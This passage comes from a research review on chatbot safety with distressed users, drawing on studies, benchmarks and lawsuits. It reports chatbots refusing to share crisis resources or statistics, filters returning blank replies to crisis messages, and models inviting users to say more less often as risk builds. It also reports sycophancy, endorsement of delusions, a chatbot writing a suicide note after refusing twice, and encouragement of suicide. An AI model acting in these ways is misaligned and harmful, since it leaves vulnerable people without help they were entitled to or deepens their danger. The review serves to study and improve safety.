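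Even so, the results suggest that better detection won't be enough, because models can recognize distress and still respond poorly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models gave neutral, factual answers to messages they could label as crises. GPT-4o had presumably detected that something was wrong when it recommended professional help, but it still named the bridges.

### The same answer for different people

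In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much context matters by keeping each reply the same and changing the person who receives it. They prepared 48 questions on health and personal finance that almost anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An LLM judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for specific users whose circumstances it was given.

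The answers averaged about 5 (safe) when rated for a generic user, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when rated for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly too strict. For users with medium vulnerability, the health answers dropped to about 4, while the financial answers stayed near 5. The pattern was similar for all three models.

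This shows how a test can overestimate safety when it scores replies without considering a particular user. A model could do well on such a test and still give poor advice to the most vulnerable people. The result doesn't show that the models misread anyone, because they were given no information about the users.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models one, three or five facts about the user in the question. Safety scores for answers to highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than when the judge had no information about the user.

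Part of that gap may be unavoidable. The judge had a profile with 14 facts, while the model had five at most. The judge may also have marked down almost any advice to someone in serious trouble, however careful it was. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. They also didn't test conversations with people in crisis, where a missing fact could matter more or the danger could be more obvious.

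The researchers had expected the choice of facts to make a difference. In one version of the experiment, they added the facts that professionals considered most important for safe advice, and in the other, the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The scores were not significantly different, largely because the two lists were so similar. For health questions, the lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. Users therefore seem to choose the right facts, at least when they say what they would disclose. But five facts are too few to describe a complicated life, so a chatbot will often have to ask for more to give a vulnerable person safe advice.

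## Do failures grow as a conversation gets longer?

In most tests so far, chatbots' replies to troubled users got worse on average as the conversation went on. Yet a longer conversation ought to help if a chatbot needs more than five facts to advise a vulnerable person safely, because it gives the user time to mention them. Some recent models do become more careful as a conversation continues.

A chatbot is more likely to fail at some point in a long conversation than in a short one, even if its replies don't get worse. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of being harmful (an invented figure). The chance of at least one harmful reply would be 18% in a conversation with 10 replies, 64% with 50 replies, and 87% with 100. Tests that score each reply separately can show whether the chance of harm per reply also rises as the conversation gets longer.

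### Ten turns with a simulated patient

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) uses an automated test, SIM-VAIL, that scores replies in this way. The test has 30 simulated users, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, permission to do something risky, or a close bond with the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to 10 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply.

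An LLM judge rated every reply from 1 to 10 on 39 aspects of behaviour. Three psychiatrists had chosen 13 of these as especially relevant to mental health risk, including flattering the user, helping with risky plans, encouraging dependence and glamorising symptoms.

The researchers were looking for loops in which supportive replies reinforce the user's problem. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether touching a door handle has contaminated them. The chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a while, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. The first reassurance may be harmless, so a test of single replies would miss the loop.

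Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. It also rose early and sharply when users wanted the chatbot to be their main source of closeness or to treat an extreme state as admirable. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the replies got worse and then improved.

Users with psychosis and mania received the worst replies overall, and users with obsessive-compulsive disorder the least worrying, so the door-handle loop is one of the milder cases. Grok 4 had the highest average score for concerning behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played all the users, which may have affected its score. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok.

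Two different judge models gave similar risk scores, with a correlation of 0.9. A psychiatrist on the team also checked the scoring, and the judge separated known high-risk conversations from low-risk ones almost perfectly. The University of Oxford, which helped lead the work, reports substantial agreement between the judge and clinicians who evaluated the same interactions. This agreement is more reassuring than the near-perfect separation, because clear-cut conversations are easier to separate than the many in between.

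A chatbot that did badly on one of Weilnhammer and colleagues' 13 measures usually did badly on most of them. A single scale running from good therapeutic replies to harmful ones accounted for 62% of the variation across the measures. The next most important scale, which separated unhealthy closeness from more open harm, accounted for only about 9%. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of harm can increase another, but their scores suggest that this is the exception.

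It is uncertain how much failures increase as a conversation gets longer. The simulated users were trying to expose failures and may have pushed harder in later turns, which would exaggerate the increase. But the model playing the user could also end a conversation early once it judged that the test had achieved its purpose. If the worst conversations ended first, the later turns would look safer than they should. The University of Oxford also cautions that a stress test doesn't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

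### Six turns with an angrier user

In a test like SIM-VAIL, a conversation can become more emotional as it gets longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of emotion. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the length the same and varied the emotion.

The simulated users had mostly done or seen something questionable and wanted to hear that it didn't matter. There were 298 scenarios, and each user had two versions, both of which talked to five models. One version had only a personality. The other also escalated in stages, starting hesitantly, building up to blame and frustration, then challenging the chatbot directly and ending in weary finality. Anger and disgust peaked around the third and fourth of six messages in the staged version but stayed nearly flat in the other.

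The staging raised the share of GPT-4o conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77%, and the share for a small Llama 3 model from 79% to 91%. The other three models broke down in more than 90% of conversations even without the staging, so their rates could not rise much.

These rates are high because the researchers counted shallow or repetitive replies as breakdowns, as well as dangerous ones. They sorted the breakdowns into three groups.

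| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective misalignment | The reply doesn't respond to the user's emotion | The chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word as the user gets angrier |
| Ethical guidance failure | The moral advice is contradictory, vague or too lenient | The chatbot plays the act down, then demands that the user take full responsibility |
| Cross-dimensional failure | Sympathy crowds out responsibility, or the reverse | The chatbot agrees that harming a shop over one vase may not feel like much |

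The researchers call the vase reply "risk-blind empathy". The chatbot seems supportive because it mirrors the user's feelings, but it doesn't challenge the excuse. In the reverse case, a user says they lost control after taking bad pills, and the chatbot replies that illegal behaviour can never be justified. A better reply would acknowledge how frightening it is to lose control and also discuss what the user should do now. The staged escalation made ethical and cross-dimensional failures more common in all five models.

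Extra training in empathy may make this worse. One of the five models was a version of the small Llama 3 model further trained on emotional support. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated it slightly higher than the original for empathy but lower for ethical guidance (6.4 against 6.6 out of 10). When Gemini 2.5 judged the same conversations, the empathy gain almost disappeared and the drop in ethical guidance was larger (6.7 against 7.2).

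A language model also labelled the breakdowns. Three people reviewed 100 of its labels, and the majority found 92 appropriate, although the reviewers often disagreed about the rest. A larger limitation is that these users were angry and defensive, and a despairing user might affect a chatbot differently. The tested models were also old when the study appeared in April 2026. The study is good evidence that rising emotion can cause failures even when the conversation is no longer, but it can't reliably show how often current chatbots fail.

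### Replaying real conversations

Jared Moore, who led the study with the question about bridges, also led *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). Instead of simulating users, this study used transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example by encouraging delusions. The full collection contains 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person, whereas a SIM-VAIL conversation has at most 20 messages.

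The researchers selected 589 conversation histories, comprising 12,591 messages, in which a chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours. Most are worrying, such as endorsing a delusion or professing romantic love, but a few are protective, such as discouraging self-harm. The model being tested reads a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which a judge scores. The process then repeats at the user's next message, still using the original transcript.

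Tests that use real histories can include a private vocabulary that a person and a chatbot have built up over weeks, which simulated users can't easily reproduce. If the two agreed long ago that "the signal" means a message from a hidden intelligence, then "I got the signal at work today" is alarming, though it looks ordinary on its own. A language model writes a simulated user's delusions, so they may resemble examples that other models already recognise. Moore and colleagues describe the real chats as highly individual and rooted in each person's circumstances.

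The user never responds to the new reply, so the test can't show whether a safer model would have calmed the person down 50 messages earlier and kept the conversation from reaching this point. The test also depends on very few people, some of whom contributed far more material than others. However, when the researchers left out each person in turn, the main differences between models stayed in the same direction.

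### Which behaviours have declined?

Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o. The table compares the chatbots' original replies with those of two models that answered the same messages later.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Emotional or romantic closeness | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
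| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o did much better when the conversations were replayed, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked ones that went badly, and a second attempt after an unusually bad one is usually better. The replays also lacked the system prompts and memories of earlier chats that may have shaped the original replies, so they may make models look safer than they are for real users.

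GPT-5.4 is an improvement on GPT-4o. It also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots.

Progress hasn't been steady, though. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, produced delusional content in only 32.3% of its replies. GPT-5.4 is sycophantic about as often as GPT-4 Turbo, so OpenAI has mostly undone an earlier rise in sycophancy.

Results for other companies' models were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness in 27.0% of its replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20 expressed closeness in 53.4% of its replies and helped with harm in 11.6%, nearly the same rate of helping with harm as in the original conversations.

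Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before it answered made little difference. One Qwen model's private reasoning suggests why this may not help. The model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but "within the narrative, I am 'alive'" because of the user's love. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its answer, but this is unusually direct evidence of a chatbot treating a conversation as fiction when the user later reported real harm.

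### Hundreds of earlier messages

The main test shows models at most 20 messages at a time, but Moore and colleagues also ran versions with more of the earlier conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

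The researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same kind of behaviour, because the model might have been copying bad replies from earlier in the transcript. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of closeness by about 6, and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4. Sycophancy and help with harm showed no clear change.

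This is the best evidence that length itself matters, but it isn't conclusive. The extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, so they added more of the user's beliefs and distress as well as more text. The main comparison also included only conversations long enough to supply the extra messages, and the longest conversations may have been the most severe. A test that put 350 messages about recipes before the same final message would isolate the effect of length.

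### Adam Raine and OpenAI's safeguards

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published "Helping people when they need it most", a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but break its own rules in an answer many messages later.

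On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company for wrongful death and negligence. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* sets out their allegations that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with Adam's homework to encouraging his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family, and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. The center advised the family's lawyers, so the case study presents the family's side. Fortune (2025) reports that the lawsuit also alleges OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them.

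OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing that November, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both sides' figures could be correct. Some of ChatGPT's mentions of suicide may have been in the referrals themselves, so the sixfold figure doesn't show how many mentions were harmful. The 100 referrals also don't show that the rest of the conversation was safe.

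The case was still ongoing in March 2026, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, and no verdict or settlement seems to have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints that other plaintiffs filed in one week in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general.

The family describes a shift from homework to personal trouble, which is common among people who come to rely on chatbots. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and gradually moved on to their relationships and distress. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one said. Such users don't begin with the kind of crisis message that short tests contain.

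In November 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often handled a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm well, but did much worse in longer conversations that resembled how teenagers talk to them.

### Chatbots that became more careful

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that some models can improve over a long conversation. They played Lee, the simulated user with delusions who asked chatbots to write a letter to his relatives. Lee was depressed and withdrawn and came to believe he was living in a computer simulation. The team tested five models at his first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

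At first, GPT-4o wrote, "I don't experience emotions or consciousness." By the end, it told Lee, "I am an emergent mind." It also accepted his idea that his medication was dulling his view of the simulation, and suggested he record what he noticed without it. Grok 4.1 Fast shifted to a mystical, verse-like style, with lines such as "Thursdays leak because they're watercolor gods". When Lee brought up suicide, Grok encouraged him in the same style.

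Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more cautious as the conversation went on. Late in one exchange, Claude asked Lee, who was afraid of a mirror, "Will you step away from the mirror and call someone?" Claude used plain, urgent language, as a worried friend might, and borrowed none of Lee's vocabulary except the mirror.

The evidence comes from one simulated character, so it doesn't show that these two models would be as careful with everyone. But one clear example is enough to disprove the idea that a long conversation must weaken a model's safeguards.

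Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 scripted messages, one a day, to 15 models. The script portrayed a stressed, sleepless man whose odd experiences slowly developed into psychotic beliefs, some of them about the AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated when each model began to treat his condition as a possible mental health problem.

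| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | Days on which it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also never raised the problem. They responded to the man's decline by offering more emotional support, without challenging his beliefs. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem early but never suggested that he take a break from talking to it. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 treated him as ill too soon.

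The man's condition became more obvious every day, so a model that detected it on day 22 may have done so because the signs were clearer, not because there were more messages. The script was also fixed, so he kept getting worse however good the replies were. A real user who took Claude's advice on day 3 might not have sent the remaining 27 messages.

### What drives the decline?

The best-supported explanation for why failures grow is that earlier bad replies make later exchanges worse. The University of Oxford reports that when the SIM-VAIL researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges were safer. Because this was an experiment, it shows that the reply itself affected what followed, whether by influencing the model or the user. In another set of simulated chats, *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language grew much less when the chatbot adjusted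 its replies to how delusional the user currently sounded.

In Deng and colleagues' test, rising emotion also made GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 model fail more often in conversations of the same length. This fits the activation measurements, in which persona drift depended largely on the user's latest message. But the emotion in that test was anger, and nobody has repeated the comparison with despairing users and current models.

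The evidence that length itself makes failures worse is weaker. Only Moore and colleagues' results suggest that it has an effect of its own, and they couldn't separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of what the messages contained. Not every model gets worse, either, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer over 116 turns. Length probably does harm mainly by giving a distressed user and a chatbot that has already replied badly more time to influence each other.

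Researchers could test this by putting the same final message after three conversation histories of equal length: one about everyday tasks, one in which a distressed user gets good replies, and one in which the same user gets bad ones. If the model failed about equally often after all three, length would be the main cause. If it failed mainly after the third, improving the early replies would help more than limiting how long people can talk.

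## When does caution fail a distressed user?

The simplest way for a chatbot to avoid a harmful early reply is to say very little, whether by refusing, reciting a helpline number or switching to an official tone. This caution fails users when it closes the conversation without making them more likely to talk to someone else. Researchers can't easily say how often that happens, because they know much more about what chatbots write at these moments than about what users do next.

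An official message such as "If you are struggling, help is available" suits a poster or the foot of a news story, whose author can't know who is reading. A user who has just spent an hour describing their marriage to a chatbot may take the same message as a sign that they have said too much. In that case the message, though accurate, is a context-sensitivity failure.

### Refusing a disclosure as if it were a dangerous request

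Some refusals are plainly mistaken because the chatbot treats a person looking for help or facts much like a person looking for a suicide method. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 RAND test in which ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, and Gemini wouldn't say how many Americans die by suicide each year.

Goel and colleagues found a likely cause inside some models. They computed a "refusal direction" from the difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless instructions, using the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector. None of the instructions mentioned suicide or self-harm, but a model's position along this direction helped predict which posts by suicidal people it would refuse to engage with.

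The researchers then removed the direction from the activations of a small Llama model. On a set of Reddit posts that included every post the model had originally refused to answer, its refusals fell from 34% to under 1%. So the same mechanism that makes the model refuse to help with a crime also seems to make it turn away people who confide in it.

After the refusals were removed, however, the share of replies with at least one fault rose from 48% to 72%, and Llama mentioned suicide or self-harm by name less often. Outright refusal was also mostly limited to a few models. A small Phi model refused most often, on 21% to 28% of posts depending on the collection, while five of the eight models almost never refused.

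### Fewer invitations to keep talking

A chatbot can also withdraw while staying polite. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested for this in OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took seven risk factors from a review of 50 years of research: hopelessness, stressful life events, a diagnosis of depression, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, past self-harm, past suicidal thoughts, and past suicide attempts. They wrote statements expressing these factors and arranged the statements in five random orders, each representing a fictional client.

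In July 2025, 43 American clinicians and trainees played the clients. They put each statement into their own words, sent it to the model, and marked which of five behaviors the reply showed, for a total of 829 marked replies.

| What the clinicians looked for | How often the model did it |
|---|---|
| Names the specific risk | On the first message, 27% for past suicidal thoughts and 85% for past self-harm |
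| Shows empathy or concern | Nearly always |
| Encourages the user to seek support | Nearly always |
| Gives a specific resource, such as a named crisis line | 41% |
| Invites the user to say more about the risk | 14% |

Invitations became even rarer as the risk factors accumulated. The estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% when a message about past self-harm came first in a conversation, and 0.8% when it came seventh. The model's replies also became more likely to name the risk, so the drop wasn't due to a failure to detect it.

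Judd and colleagues consider a chatbot's withdrawal a hazard because it runs against clinical practice. Asking people about suicide doesn't put the idea in their heads and may make such thoughts less likely, according to research they cite. Treatments that address suicide directly have also worked better than those that avoid it. They warn that withdrawal could discourage users from seeking help, but they infer this from studies of people, since no one in distress took part in the experiment.

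The decline could also be an effect of conversation length. Every message added exactly one risk factor, so a model that asks fewer questions late in any conversation would have produced the same result. Seven messages about a house move would make a good control. The low rate at the start is more striking than the decline, because the model invited users to go on only one time in twenty even then, which left the rate little room to fall.

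This is only one model, and a fairly old one. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, which compares several general-purpose models side by side, also describes replies that often showed empathy but could fail to acknowledge risk, offer a resource or continue the conversation. That test used single messages, so it can't show whether those models also withdrew over time.

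OLMo's training data and code are public, unlike those of ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers could search the data for conversations that mention suicide and count how many replies end with a referral and how many with a question. They could then rewrite the endings, retrain the model and see whether it asks more questions. Judd and colleagues leave the cause of the failure to later work, but this is one of the few cases where outsiders could find it.

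### Incomplete referrals

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of crisis replies, mostly concerns the opposite omission. For this project of the AI data company Scale AI, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Nearly all have either one or three user messages. Each conversation has its own list of about ten yes-or-no criteria, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded nearly nine-tenths of the drafted criteria and added many of their own.

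Three LLM judges marked the final reply in each conversation. A model's score is the share of the weighted criteria it met, averaged over all conversations.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 88.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2% |

The median score of the 25 models was 71.4%. Replies that the clinicians had edited or written themselves scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria. The models rarely moralised or suggested anything harmful. They did much worse at offering steps to calm the user down, and the median model met only 46% of the criteria for this.

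In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one of the resource actions that the clinicians had asked for. The rate was 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 and 69.6% for the weakest model. This result drew the most attention. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported the research as showing that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

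When models missed an action the clinicians wanted, they had usually made a generic suggestion instead of recommending a particular service or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that in 94.5% of them the model did encourage the user to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they trusted. If the sample is representative, models gave no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis.

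### One reply under two standards

Suppose a user says they have felt hopeless for weeks. One chatbot replies, "I'm sorry you're going through this. Please call or text 988," which is the American crisis line. Another replies, "That sounds exhausting. What have the last few days been like?" Judd and colleagues' ideal reply both invites the user to go on and offers a resource, so they would mark the first reply down for lacking the invitation and the second for lacking the resource.

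*DistressBench* would probably score a bare referral to 988 higher than a warm reply that omits the number. None of its seven groups of criteria is about keeping the conversation going, although individual clinicians could add such a criterion. In the paper's made-up example of the format, acknowledging the user's pain is worth 12 points and giving the 988 number is worth 18. On those two criteria alone, the bare referral would get 60% and the warm reply 40%.

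The scoring also rewards repetition, because the judges credit only the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample of 200, the chatbot had suggested a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A user who has already said they won't call might be relieved not to hear the suggestion again. When Rein and colleagues gave credit for earlier replies, the scores agreed less well with clinicians' marks. But those clinicians had been told to mark only the final reply, so the comparison can't show which rule is better.

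Longer replies also tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the median for all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalize length too heavily, since a safety plan takes up space, but few people in a crisis want to read a reply that long.

Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own replies, each beside one that met a criterion the model had missed. Once they had read the criterion, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but they often still judged their own to be better. When the missing item was a resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39% of their explanations. Models tend to prefer their own writing, so this isn't strong evidence that the omissions were right, but it does suggest that reminding a model what a referral is won't be enough to make it offer one.

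### Silence instead of an answer

A filter can cut off a conversation entirely. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts at the *DistressBench* conversations. The same 46 conversations got empty replies all three times, within seconds, which suggests an automatic block rather than the model's own output. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the block came from Anthropic or from the service they used to access the model, so people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

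The filter mainly blocked people who sounded agitated. It blocked 34.2% of attempts where the user's distress was escalating and 15.3% where the user was uncontrollably angry, but only 0.8% of those in the category for suicide planning. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responds to hostility and not to danger. But they also found that, across all the categories, 17.8% of attempts returned an empty response when the user was planning some kind of harm, compared with 2.4% when they were only thinking about it, which complicates that conclusion.

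The newer Claude Fable 5.1 returned far fewer blank responses (1.7%), so its overall score was higher. But it did slightly worse than Fable 5 on the conversations that both versions answered. A test that counted blank responses as safe refusals would not have ranked the two versions by the quality of their help.

Trauma survivors seem to be among those affected. Fable 5 gave no final reply in 20.7% of attempts where something had triggered distress from an earlier trauma. Across all 25 models, this category also had the second-lowest scores, after self-harm without suicidal intent. It includes accidents and bereavement as well as abuse, so the 20.7% isn't a refusal rate for abuse survivors, and there seems to be no published one. The nearest other evidence is that a content filter stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from classifying 14 crisis posts.

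Survivors have particular reason to take a chatbot's silence badly, because many have already told someone who didn't believe them or changed the subject. When a filter misfires and the screen stays blank, they can't tell why, and they may conclude that what happened to them is too shameful to discuss even with a machine.

### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, the young woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, died in February 2025. She had moved back in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and was seeing a therapist in person. According to RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, her best friend found her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop about six months after her death.

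Chatterjee read Rottenberg's ChatGPT log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters, and gave it a popular Reddit prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. When she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and listed six steps, including seeing a professional and contacting the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she contacted the line.

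That reply would score well on most tests. It named the risk, showed concern, encouraged her to seek support and gave her a specific number. The passages Chatterjee quotes contain no questions about the thoughts.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a charity for people with suicidal thoughts, reviewed the log and said the chatbot was answering Rottenberg's requests but "wasn't necessarily responding to the state of mind that she was in". Whiteside would have begun by asking when the first suicidal thought had come that morning and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Both Whiteside and Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, see shame in what Rottenberg wrote, and Whiteside says the chatbot neither recognised nor questioned it.

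Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points. She also believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and her daughter might still be alive. That is plausible, but one case can't show it, because Rottenberg might have hidden her thoughts from everyone even if ChatGPT hadn't existed.

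The log shows that kindness and repeated good advice can go on for months without anyone else finding out. The caution was also unreliable. Harry twice refused to write a farewell note, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

### After the referral

Rottenberg's case raises the question of what people do after a chatbot tells them to call someone, which none of these tests can answer. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people, more than half of whom had never tried a helpline. Only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. These people had chosen a chatbot, so they may be less keen on helplines than others in crisis, but they are also the people who would have to act on a chatbot's referral.

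Many referrals wouldn't have suited their situations. Only four of the 53 described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. For 40%, the trigger was a painful event involving another person, such as a death, an affair or a family fight. One person's only support was the boyfriend who was the problem, so advice to "reach out to someone you trust" would have left that person with him or nobody to turn to.

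Chatbots can also refer users to a service in the wrong country. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that chatbots gave American phone numbers to researchers outside the United States. *DistressBench* can't detect this mistake because it scores responses as if every user were in the United States. Training a model to do well on it might make the problem worse in other countries. A chatbot could ask which country the user is in with one short sentence, which would also keep them talking.

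OpenAI has tried to make a referral less dependent on the user. Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to name a trusted contact, who must agree to the role. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm and trained staff judge the concern serious, the contact receives a short message suggesting that they check in on the user. OpenAI gave Chatterjee no figures on how many people use the feature.

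Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called it a small step in the right direction. A user can avoid it by opening another account, and a friend who declines the role could add to the user's distress. She would prefer a trained person to be able to join the conversation. That would remove the hardest part of a referral, which is having to start again with a stranger after finally managing to say what is wrong.

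### What clinicians want from a reply

Developers can't simply ask clinicians which kind of reply is right, because clinicians disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same written guide to rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages. Their agreement scores on the different ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually accept as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD.

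Interviews showed that the psychiatrists weren't being careless. Jafari and colleagues describe three outlooks, one that puts safety first, one that focuses on keeping the person engaged, and one informed by the person's culture. If a student writes that she wants to die and that her parents must never know, a psychiatrist with the first outlook might want a crisis line number in the opening sentence. One with the second might worry that the number would end the conversation, and one with the third might ask what it would mean in her family for anyone to find out. Averaging their ratings could reward a reply that none of them would have written.

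Clinicians agree much more on what a reply contains than on how good it is. When Judd and colleagues reanalysed earlier ratings made with their five questions, agreement averaged 0.73 and was highest on whether the reply gave a specific resource. Rein and colleagues found the same contrast within one group of clinicians, whose agreement was 0.64 on whether replies met the written criteria but only about 0.05 on whether they would send the reply. This may explain why tests give so much weight to referrals, since it is much easier to agree that a reply includes a phone number than that it would make someone feel able to go on.

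The dispute over automatic referral is therefore partly about what is easy to count. Few of these experts object to mentioning a helpline. Wilcox says that a person who intends to die needs to reach a trained human, and Whiteside, who would talk about the thoughts first, also wanted Rottenberg to tell her therapist or her parents. They differ mainly on how to get the person to that help.

Whether a chatbot first suggests someone to call or asks about the user's thoughts should depend on how immediate the danger is. If the user may act tonight, it should give the emergency number for their country straight away and then stay in the conversation. Otherwise, it can ask about the thoughts first, and if the user doesn't take up a later suggestion to call someone, it should find out why instead of repeating it. Rottenberg already had a therapist, so a chatbot could have asked what she was afraid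 would happen if her therapist knew, and offered to help her write the first sentence she would say to the therapist.

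## What can developers change, and what has been shown to work?

Developers can change how a chatbot treats a distressed user at every stage, from pretraining, when the model first learns from text, to the alerts the app sends. The best evidence supports better post-training and specific instructions on how to reply. Removing dark writing from the pretraining text could backfire, and early results from features meant to bring in other people have been poor. Most published figures come from the companies that make the chatbots.

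### Choosing the pretraining text

If a chatbot sometimes writes like a doomed narrator because its training data contains stories with doomed narrators, developers could remove those stories. In the document-inference formula, a setting the model never learned would have almost no weight, however bleak the user's messages became.

But the same text also teaches a model how people express distress. On support forums, many people write "I can't do another night of this" and then explain what they mean. A model trained without such posts would have less basis for interpreting that message from a user.

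Experiments on toxic language show a trade-off of this kind. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) compared models trained on differently filtered versions of the same text. Removing the most toxic pages made the models' output less toxic but also made them worse at recognising toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues added varying amounts of 4chan text to the training data of small models. A moderate amount gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Steering could then make their output less toxic than that of models trained only on clean text.

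Insults differ from despair, so neither result settles the question for distressed users. A closer test would be to pretrain a model without crisis forums or dark fiction, then measure how well it recognises a crisis and how it replies.

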